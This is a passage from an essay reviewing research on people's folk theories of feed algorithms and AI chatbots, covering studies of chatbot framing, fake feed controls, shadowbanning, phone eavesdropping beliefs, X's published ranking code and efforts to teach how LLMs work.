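Participants in the crime experiments only read a text, whereas people who hear that a chatbot is like an assistant usually go on to use it, and may find that the description doesn't fit. To test what happens then, Khadpe and colleagues described the same conversational agent in different ways. In their first study, 140 people planned a holiday from Montreal in a text chat, choosing flights and a hotel. Beforehand, depending on their group, they read that the bot was modelled after a "trained professional travel assistant",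 a "shrewd travel executive", a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager". A fifth group got no description.

Other people had already rated the descriptions for warmth and competence. They rated the professional high on both, the executive competent but cold, the toddler warm but incompetent, and the teenager low on both. Five customer-support workers played the bot. They looked up hotels and flights in a prepared database and did not know which description each participant had read.

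| Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before the chat | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after the chat | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Willingness to keep using it | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it | 4.39 | 3.69 |

People expected less of the agent when it was described as a toddler or a teenager, and liked it more afterwards. Khadpe and colleagues explain this by saying that people judged the agent against their expectations, so finding a hotel in Berlin seemed impressive for a toddler. People who read no description had an expectation score of 2.99, almost as high as those who read about the professional or the executive. So some descriptions lowered expectations, but none raised them much.

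Warmth affected fewer measures. People who read a warm description were more willing to cooperate (4.23 against 3.85), typed and received more words (101 per conversation against 82) and spent about four minutes longer with the agent. But warmth did not affect how usable they found the agent or whether they wanted to keep using it. They also did not rate it as significantly warmer after the chat. Counts of different kinds of words in the conversations did not differ between the groups either.

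The extra words and minutes are the only changes in behaviour in the table, since everything else is an answer to a question. They also don't show that anyone believed something different about how the agent worked. Khadpe and colleagues asked participants about this to exclude those who suspected a human, and 13 did. Others were sure they had talked to software, and one suggested a database of responses. A person could hold that theory just as easily whether the agent was described as a toddler or as a professional.

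Two further studies found limits to the advantage of a modest description. In one, 120 people rated their willingness to keep using the agent. The average was 4.42 when it was described as a toddler, 3.55 as a "young student" and 3.35 as a professional. Among five descriptions of increasing competence, only the toddler stood out. In the other study, 80 people read a description without trying the agent, and they were much keener to try the professional (3.35) than the toddler (1.63). The toddler description, which pleased users most, would therefore also have kept most people from trying the agent. The groups were small, with about 20 people for each description. The agent also performed as well as a trained person, and a bot that made a toddler's mistakes would probably have gained little from being described as one.

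### Machine, tool or companion

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* comes closer to testing beliefs themselves. In November 2024, the study recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI. Some watched no video, and the others watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long. All three explained how LLMs learn from data. One then presented LLMs as machines and described how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as companions with intentions. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

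The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Factor analysis divided the capacities into three groups. The video raised ratings of cognitive capacities from 4.47 to 5.00 and of emotional ones from 1.62 to 2.15, but left physical ones, such as feeling tired, at about 1.1. The effect remained when the researchers left out five capacities that the video had mentioned, so viewers had drawn their own conclusions from the idea of a companion.

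The machine and tool videos did not change what mental capacities people attributed to LLMs, but they made people more confident that they could get an LLM to do what they wanted (5.15 and 5.39, compared with 4.70 without a video). None of the videos affected people's confidence that they could program one. People who watched the tool video trusted an LLM's output more than people who watched the companion video (4.77 compared with 4.31), which counts against the worry that people will trust a system more if they attribute more of a mind to it.

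In August 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. People answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a reply from an invented LLM called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The researchers counted how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

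The companion video changed beliefs again, but it did not change how much people relied on Theta. Participants agreed with Theta 77% of the time after the companion video, 76% without a video, 75% after the machine video and 74% after the tool video, differences that could easily be due to chance. The one exception was for replies that contradicted themselves, which participants as a whole agreed with 62% of the time and those who had watched the machine video 57% of the time. Knowing how an LLM generates text may have made them more alert to nonsense.

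This experiment tests whether a supplied description changes people's beliefs and whether those beliefs then change their actions. The descriptions changed beliefs but mostly did not change actions. The task may partly explain this, since whether an LLM has feelings matters little to a question about scuba diving. It might matter more to someone deciding whether to confide in one. Experience with the LLM also weakened the effect of the message. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who rated the LLM's cognitive capacities after working with Theta's answers gave 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who gave their ratings first.

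A few words of description may affect people less than a video does, which could be why human-like wording made so little difference in the 815-person experiment mentioned earlier.

### A control that does nothing

Researchers can separate the effect of people's beliefs about a feed from the effect of its software by giving them a control that does nothing. If the fake control makes people like their feed better, the improvement should come from their beliefs.

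*The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 paper by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, reports an interview study and an online study of feed controls, some of them fake. Viewers were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. One control was a slider for choosing more or less popular posts, and its fake version put the posts in random order. When a feed did not match what people had asked for, they often took responsibility themselves, whether the controls were real or fake. People can apparently keep believing they control a feed despite a good deal of evidence that they don't. Outside the experiment, using the platforms' real settings had little effect on people's satisfaction, and many turned to their own tricks, such as scrolling quickly past what they didn't want.

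Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, later found a much smaller effect in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025). They had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some participants had a working popularity slider, some had a fake one, and some had a button that only swapped the first two items. The others had no control and saw posts in either chronological or random order. In 2018 the fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. In the new study, the largest difference between any two groups was 0.13 points, between the working slider and the random feed without a control. A follow-up with 123 people who used their own Twitter feeds gave similar results.

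Hsu and colleagues suggest that belief may not fully explain the earlier effect. In 2018 people saw only ten posts at a time, so moving even a fake slider brought them new ones. In the later study they could keep scrolling, so they had less need for the slider.

Hsu and colleagues still think that expectations made some difference, because people who used a slider, real or fake, felt slightly more in control and were slightly more satisfied. With the fake slider, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12%. But only 28% of the people who had the fake slider used it, and people who choose to use a slider may also be easier to please. The researchers adjusted for only some differences between people, such as familiarity with social media. The study measured how people felt about the feed, and its only evidence of how beliefs affect behavior is whether people tried the slider.

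### Advertisements for imaginary cars

Outside experiments, people sometimes do things that are very hard to explain without a folk theory. De Seta and Friedman (2025) report in *Algorithms Don't Make the Rules* that Instagram creators began captioning their videos with AI-generated advertisements for fictional cars because they believed Instagram's recommendation algorithms would favour videos with such captions. De Seta and Friedman give no figures on how many people did this or whether it worked.

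An advertisement for a car that doesn't exist can't sell anything and doesn't describe the video, so the creator's belief about the ranking is the obvious reason for posting it. Some creators may only have copied a caption from a successful account, but even they probably thought the caption had contributed to the success. By contrast, when Lucas, one of the Facebook users Bucher interviewed, liked his friends' posts to spread them further, he may also have enjoyed the posts.

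Evidence of this kind is persuasive about individuals, but it is little help in judging how often beliefs affect behaviour, because researchers notice strange captions but not the creators who heard the same theory and ignored it. The study by Eslami and colleagues has a similar limitation, as it had no comparison group for the people who said they had started to steer their feeds.

### How strong is the evidence?

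The best-supported claim is that a supplied metaphor can change beliefs. In two separate samples, with random assignment and a group that saw no video, the companion video moved ratings of cognitive and emotional capacities by about half a point out of seven. The crime experiments suggest that a single word has a much weaker effect. All of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes, so they can't show whether the effects last.

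Moderate evidence suggests that beliefs and behaviour are associated. Feed users describe many things they do because of their theories, but researchers have mostly relied on these descriptions and seldom observed the behaviour itself.

The claim that beliefs cause behaviour has the least experimental support. People talked longer to an agent described in warm terms, and the machine video made people a little less willing to accept contradictory answers. But changing what people thought about an LLM's mind did not change their overall reliance on it.

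The car captions suggest a reason for the mixed results. A creator who believes the theory behind them knows exactly what to do, and doing it takes almost no effort. Believing that an LLM has intentions doesn't help anyone decide whether to accept its answer about Port Royal. The experiments with AI have mostly changed general impressions like this one, while the folk theories that people collect about feeds are often instructions.

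The belief that a chatbot uses a database gives people a reason not to check its answers, but doesn't stop them from checking. To test whether the belief changes what people do, researchers could explain to a random half of a group of regular users how a chatbot composes its replies, then count how often each half opens the links in those replies over the following month.

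## How accurate are folk theories, and does accuracy matter?

Some of Kempton's informants thought a thermostat worked like a tap. They were wrong about the furnace, but their theory helped them keep the house comfortable and gave them a reason to turn the heating down. Whether that makes it a good theory depends on how we judge theories, by how accurately they describe a system or by how well they help people reach their goals.

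Drawing on cognitive science, DeVito and colleagues argue that folk theories have more to do with usefulness than provable correctness. A theory can still fail badly by this standard, for example if it leads someone to misjudge who will see a post, with humiliating results. DeVito and colleagues cite evidence from developmental psychology that people rework or replace a theory when it stops being useful.

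People can do this only if they notice that the theory has failed. Anyone can feel whether a room is warm, but Michael, the musician who announced his album at what he considered the perfect time, never learned how the post would have done on another day. A theory about a feed can therefore seem useful for years without helping. Usefulness also depends on the goal. The belief that Facebook hides posts is enough to make someone look up a neglected friend, but a regulator would need to know which posts it hides and why.

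### Shadowbanning

Shadowbanning means reducing how many people see a user's posts without telling the user. *Shadowbanning* (Nicholas, 2022) lists sex workers, conservatives and Black Lives Matter supporters among those who accuse platforms of doing it. Users usually infer it from their own engagement numbers. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026) cites a representative American survey in which 44% of the people who thought they had been shadowbanned pointed to a drop in likes and other reactions, and 42% had looked for their posts from a second account.

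Platforms have denied shadowbanning. *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech's Big Problem* quotes Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, who said in 2020, "Shadowbanning is not a thing." According to a 2022 post on Inforrm, a blog about media law, platforms usually base such denials on the word's original meaning from 2001, which was hiding a user's posts from everyone else. Most users now mean that an algorithm shows their posts to fewer people, and most platforms admit to doing this. Gillespie (2022), in *Do Not Recommend*, says YouTube and Facebook have acknowledged it most clearly, in their "borderline content" policies. Facebook and Instagram belong to the same company. Mosseri's denial and the users' complaint could therefore both be true, because they were using the word differently.

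Kelley Cotter (2023), in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, argues that platforms' denials of shadowbanning do harm even when they are literally true. She interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied what influencers wrote and filmed about shadowbanning. People assume that a company knows its own algorithm best, so it can use that authority to make users doubt what they have learned from experience and make their criticism look uninformed. Cotter calls this "black box gaslighting". She adds that a platform's own account is partial and that users' understanding has value. *Platform gaslighting* later extended the idea to Jewish, Palestinian and sex-positive creators, who felt that platforms dismissed and belittled their experiences.

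X has since disclosed much more. In August 2026 it published code that includes its visibility filters. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) describes mechanisms that determine whether X shows a post to strangers or silently drops it from recommendations. The same week, X began testing a page where people can check whether it has restricted their posts (Bell, 2026, *X is testing a tool…*). The page was hard to use. *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (Begeek, 2026) notes that it mostly supplied aggregate statistics in raw data files, and that the published code still left out some of the rules. In September, X started telling people when local laws had reduced the visibility of their posts (Washenko, 2026, *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility*).

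These disclosures support the general belief that platforms quietly reduce the reach of some posts, but neither they nor Cotter's argument shows that a platform did this to a particular person. A bad week for someone's videos is still poor evidence of a shadowban, even if a company's denial does little to rule one out.

Researchers who have tested for shadowbans from outside the platforms have found mixed results. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* (2020) examined Twitter's explanation that bugs had caused the restrictions users noticed. Bugs should affect accounts more or less at random, but the restricted accounts clustered among people who interacted with each other, so the explanation was unlikely. Ibrahim and Girmay also cite a 2023 study that repeatedly tested about 25,000 American Twitter accounts and found that shadowbans were rare and mostly affected accounts that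 behaved like bots.

In April 2026, Ibrahim and Girmay recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 TikTok videos from 67 accounts on opposing sides of three issues: immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. When they treated each of the 556,946 readings as separate evidence, one side seemed to get less reach, and the gap looked extremely unlikely to be due to chance. But a video that has few views at noon will also have few at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no information. The readings came from only 67 accounts, with an average of over 8,000 per account. When Ibrahim and Girmay compared accounts instead of readings, the gap disappeared.

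Part of the apparent gap came from account size. The researchers measured views per 1,000 followers, and the accounts ranged from about 2,500 followers to 22 million. If the smallest account got 5,000 views on a video and the largest got a million, the smallest would score 2,000 and the largest about 45, even if TikTok treated both alike. The side that looked suppressed had the larger accounts, and its posts about Israel and Palestine were mostly in Arabic.

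The study can rule out moderate or large differences between the two sides on Trump and on Israel and Palestine, but not small ones. It found too few videos about immigration to draw the same conclusion there. It also can't rule out that TikTok held back individual videos. Critics of Trump and supporters of Palestinians got more reactions per view than their opponents, and Ibrahim and Girmay think this keener audience better explains what looks like a shadowban. They concede that the higher rate doesn't rule out suppression. If TikTok showed a video only to a creator's most loyal followers, its reactions per view would also rise.

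Years of complaints about shadowbans probably encouraged X to build its tool, so the belief is useful in public campaigns. It can harm a creator who acts on it. If she blames a shadowban for her low views, she may give up a subject she cares about, and if the video was dull, she gains nothing. Her theory needs to be more accurate than a public campaign's, because she suffers the consequences of a mistake herself.

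### Are phones listening?

Many people believe that their phones listen to conversations so that companies can target advertisements. Typically, they talk about something with a friend and soon see an advertisement for it.

Technical tests have not supported the belief that phones secretly listen to people to target advertisements. In *Panoptispy*, Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) examined 17,260 Android apps, ran thousands of them on phones with an automated program, and analysed what the phones sent over the internet. They found no app that secretly recorded and sent sound, although some apps sent images or videos of the user's screen to other companies. In a simpler test in 2019, the security company Wandera played pet food advertisements to two phones for half an hour a day over three days, and left two identical phones in a silent room. The phones exposed to the advertisements showed no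 extra pet food advertisements and did not use noticeably more data.

Neither test could prove that no phone ever listens. An automated program doesn't use an app as a person would, and an app could convert speech to text on the phone and send a message too small to stand out. Continuous recording would be easier to detect, because even low-quality audio at 24 kilobits per second would produce about 173 megabytes over 16 hours a day, or 5 gigabytes a month. Marketing companies have also encouraged the belief that phones listen. In 2024 the news site 404 Media published sales material in which Cox Media Group claimed to use conversations picked up by smart devices for advertising. A sales claim is weak evidence that the technology worked, but it makes the theory harder to dismiss.

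Ordinary tracking explains most of these experiences. Companies collect people's searches, purchases, locations and website visits, and can link people who know each other. Suppose a woman tells a friend over dinner about hiking boots she has been looking at online. If an advertising system has data showing that the two are friends, or that their phones often share a wifi network, it may show the friend advertisements for boots too. The woman's browsing led to both the conversation and the advertisement. Coincidence also contributes. If one in a thousand advertisements happens to match something a person said, someone who sees 100 a day will notice about three matches a month and forget the nearly 3,000 advertisements that didn't match.

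The belief that apps listen through phone microphones is not very accurate, and its usefulness is mixed. People who hold it are right that companies know a great deal about them, but it leads them to the wrong defence. Switching off an app's microphone access doesn't stop companies from recording people's searches, purchases and locations.

### Feed theories and the published code

X's code allows a comparison of some theories with a real ranking system. The comparison is loose, because researchers collected most of the theories from Facebook users about ten years earlier, and a theory that was right about Facebook could be wrong about X.

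| Belief | What X has published | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Interacting with people brings you more of their posts | The system ranks posts by how likely you are to respond to them | Good |
| Posts with many likes reach more people | The formula uses predicted likes from each viewer and does not count existing ones | Partly right |
| People who post constantly can't fill your feed | A second post from the same account keeps 62.5% of its score | Good |
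| Telling the platform what you dislike changes your feed | A predicted "not interested" carries a large negative weight | Good in direction |
| The platform shows posts at random | Posts are sorted by score | Poor |
| The platform favours its owner's side | The current ranking rules are inside a trained model | Can't tell |

The belief about likes is wrong only about the formula, which never adds up a post's likes. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, explains that the model learned in training that posts attracting a lot of attention may interest other people. Popularity can therefore still help a post.

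The code is less useful for checking the belief about favouritism. According to the institute, earlier versions openly showed preferences for posts by Elon Musk, X's owner, and also contained measurements comparing Republican and Democratic posts. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that the version X released in January 2026 replaced hand-written features with a model that predicts engagement. Any bias would now be in what the model has learned, so reading the code can't confirm it or rule it out. De Seta and Friedman say that Musk has repeatedly had the system changed to spread his own posts, which makes suspicion reasonable.

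An accurate theory can also go out of date. De Seta and Friedman recount that Facebook once gave its "angry" and "sad" reactions more weight than likes, then reversed the policy after its own researchers found that it spread misinformation and clickbait. A user who believed that anger spreads was right about the weights until Facebook changed them without notice. X changes its weights much more often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a reading of the code from early December 2026, the commentator Mick traces the weight of "not interested" from −43.2 in August to −55.72, with three steps in between.

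Even these exact numbers need interpretation. The penalty has grown, but it has become slightly smaller relative to the value of a like, which rose from 0.5 to 0.708. A predicted "not interested" cancelled out about 86 predicted likes in August (43.2 ÷ 0.5) and about 79 in December.

Mick also found that X had begun checking for labels on posts that push people to reply. Under this rule, a post with the label gets no credit for the replies X expects it to attract. One of the participants in DeVito's study asked followers to comment because the platform seemed to reward comments, and on X that could now backfire. Mick thought the rule was probably in force but could not confirm it, because one switch was missing from the public code. Even people who follow X's code closely still have to guess, though about far smaller details than most users do.

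### Six half-truths about language models

Folk theories about feeds come from people who can't see the code. The theories Lin discusses also come from experts, because he uses "folk" to describe the kind of explanation rather than the speaker's expertise. "Stochastic parrots" began as shorthand for a critique of large models that covered their scale, the origins of their data and the harms of human-like text, as well as the claim that the models string words together without meaning. "A blurry JPEG of the Web" was an analogy about data compression, and "bullshit generators" relied on a philosopher's definition of bullshit as indifference to truth. Each became a folk theory when people used it as a complete account of what LLMs are.

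Some evidence suggests that experts and other people think alike about AI. In *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. The two groups expressed similar perceptions, and both relied on ideas about what makes humans distinctive.

Lin identifies six misconceptions, each of which contains some truth.

| Misconception | What it gets right | What it confuses | Resulting error |
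|---|---|---|---|
| LLMs are just autocomplete | Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text | The training task and the finished product | Dismissing what a product can do, especially with tools |
| LLMs give the average of the internet | They learn which continuations are likely | All the answers a model could give and the one it gave | Thinking that bland answers are inevitable |
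| LLMs just memorise their training data | They compress the data and sometimes repeat it word for word | Compressed patterns and stored text | Treating every answer as copied |
| LLMs remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, and products may store notes elsewhere | The weights, the current conversation and outside storage | Trusting a chatbot to have learned, or assuming it keeps nothing |
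| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Changes to the weights and filters around the model | Assuming that removing it is easy and costs nothing |
| LLMs think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Ability at a task and being an agent with aims | Treating them as people, or dismissing their abilities |

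A numerical example illustrates the misconception about averages. Suppose a model continues "The sky was" with "grey" at 50%, "blue" at 30% and "bruised" at 1%. If the software always picks the most likely word, every story has a grey sky, but if it picks words in proportion to their probabilities, about one story in a hundred has a bruised sky. The blandness comes from a setting in the product, which the company can change.

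The belief that a separate filter censors a chatbot's replies is only partly right for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights are public. Its official app does filter replies, interrupting or overwriting them on sensitive subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The rest of the censorship is in the model's weights, so outside groups had to alter the model itself to reduce its refusals.

Not everyone would call the idea that LLMs are next-word predictors a misconception. *PatchLens*, a project to teach non-experts about LLMs, lists understanding an LLM "as a 'next-token predictor'" among its learning objectives (a token is a word or part of a word). Unlike the database theory, this idea explains why a model's false statements sound as confident as its true ones, since the model produces both in the same way.

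The two positions partly agree, because Lin accepts that prediction accurately describes the mechanism but objects to the word "just". One of his examples is a model that scored 0.83 on a genomics test when it could query scientific databases, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. The model with database access still predicted one token at a time, so knowing that it predicts tokens isn't enough to judge how well the whole system performs.

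However, Lin infers the errors from what the slogans imply and from the wording of publishers' policies. He did not measure whether people who say "just autocomplete" underestimate chatbots. For the many Americans who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, "it predicts the next word" would probably correct a bigger mistake than it introduces. For an official deciding what AI systems can do, the mistake it introduces could be the bigger one.

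Lin judges theories by their accuracy, but a less accurate theory is sometimes safer. The American Psychological Association warns that the organisation running a generative AI will probably have access to whatever people enter. Lin criticises this guidance because products differ in what they store and who can see it. He is right that they differ, but an author who can't find out how a product stores text is better off assuming that the organisation can see it. Few people seem to overestimate a company's access, judging by the hotel study, in which the ChatGPT drawings left OpenAI out. Someone who keeps a medical record out of a chatbot because "it learns from my chats" is wrong to think that chatting changes the model's weights. But companies may keep logs and train later models on them, so the precaution makes sense.

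### Teaching people how a chatbot works

If a wrong theory of a chatbot leads to bad decisions, an obvious remedy is to show people how the model works. PatchLens does this with two techniques researchers use to inspect models. An LLM processes text in a series of layers, and the "logit lens" shows which words each layer's intermediate result is closest to. A learner can watch the prediction form in a grid, with one row for each piece of the prompt and one column for each layer. In "activation patching", the learner drags a cell from one grid to another to transfer an intermediate result between prompts. For example, a model given "The Colosseum is in the city of" predicts "Rome". The model predicts "Paris" after the learner drops in a cell from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which shows that it was using the information in that cell.

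The researchers randomly assigned 61 people with no formal background in AI to PatchLens or to Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a small model is built. On a 13-question multiple-choice test afterwards, PatchLens users averaged 7.44 correct answers and Transformer Explainer users 8.66. With so few people, the true difference could be anywhere from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. Guessing would give about 3.25 correct answers, but nobody took the test beforehand, so the study can't show how much either group learned.

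The groups differed more in what they did. Twenty-one of the 32 PatchLens users wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with one of the 29 others. Many of their prompts reused a form from the tutorial with new content. After a lesson showing that a model has access only to its prompt and its weights, one person typed, "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". PatchLens users also found the session slightly less mentally demanding (7 versus 8 out of 10).

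PatchLens users rated their own understanding about as highly as the other group did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), although they answered fewer questions correctly. On a common scale, their ratings averaged 4.8 percentage points above their accuracy, while the other group's averaged 10.5 points below. The researchers could not determine whether people in either group could tell which topics they had understood. Looking inside a model can also lower people's confidence. In an earlier workshop, 13 philosophy graduate students tried the logit lens, and some of the most confident became less so. One wrote, "I think I understand a lot less about how LLMs work".

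Some other trials ask people to rate themselves, so the gap between ratings and scores affects how their results should be interpreted. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants played the part of a model going through its training. They reported higher AI literacy than a comparison group (55.22 against 51.44), a difference of a little over half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium effect. Trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points in both groups, which the researchers suggest may be because both had heard about AI's limitations. If so, acting out the training added little to the drop in trust.

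Teaching can also fail. *PatchLens* describes a 2025 trial by Zhao and colleagues in which interactive lessons improved people's understanding of three topics, including fairness, but scores for understanding language models fell in every group, including the one that had no lesson.

The most discouraging result on behaviour comes from another 2025 trial, by Puppart and Aru. They gave people a short explanation of how ChatGPT works and where it goes wrong. The explanation did not reduce how often people accepted incorrect recommendations, and it made them ignore correct ones more often. A general warning can easily lead people to reject correct answers, because it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of each. If a warning lowers both rates to 70%, the user avoids four wrong answers but also rejects 16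 right ones.

Longer or more practical teaching has worked better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) found that a two-hour workshop made middle-school students better at rewording their questions to a chatbot and at judging its answers in a science task. Vu and colleagues (2026) found that "inoculation" training, which warns people about misleading material before they meet it, made students check ChatGPT's answers more. The trials differ in age group, length and task, so we can't tell from them what made the difference. But both successes concerned what students do with an answer, such as questioning or checking it, whereas Puppart and Aru mostly told people about the machine. A student who checks a fake reference will find that it doesn't exist, whether she thinks the chatbot invented it or looked it up in a faulty database.
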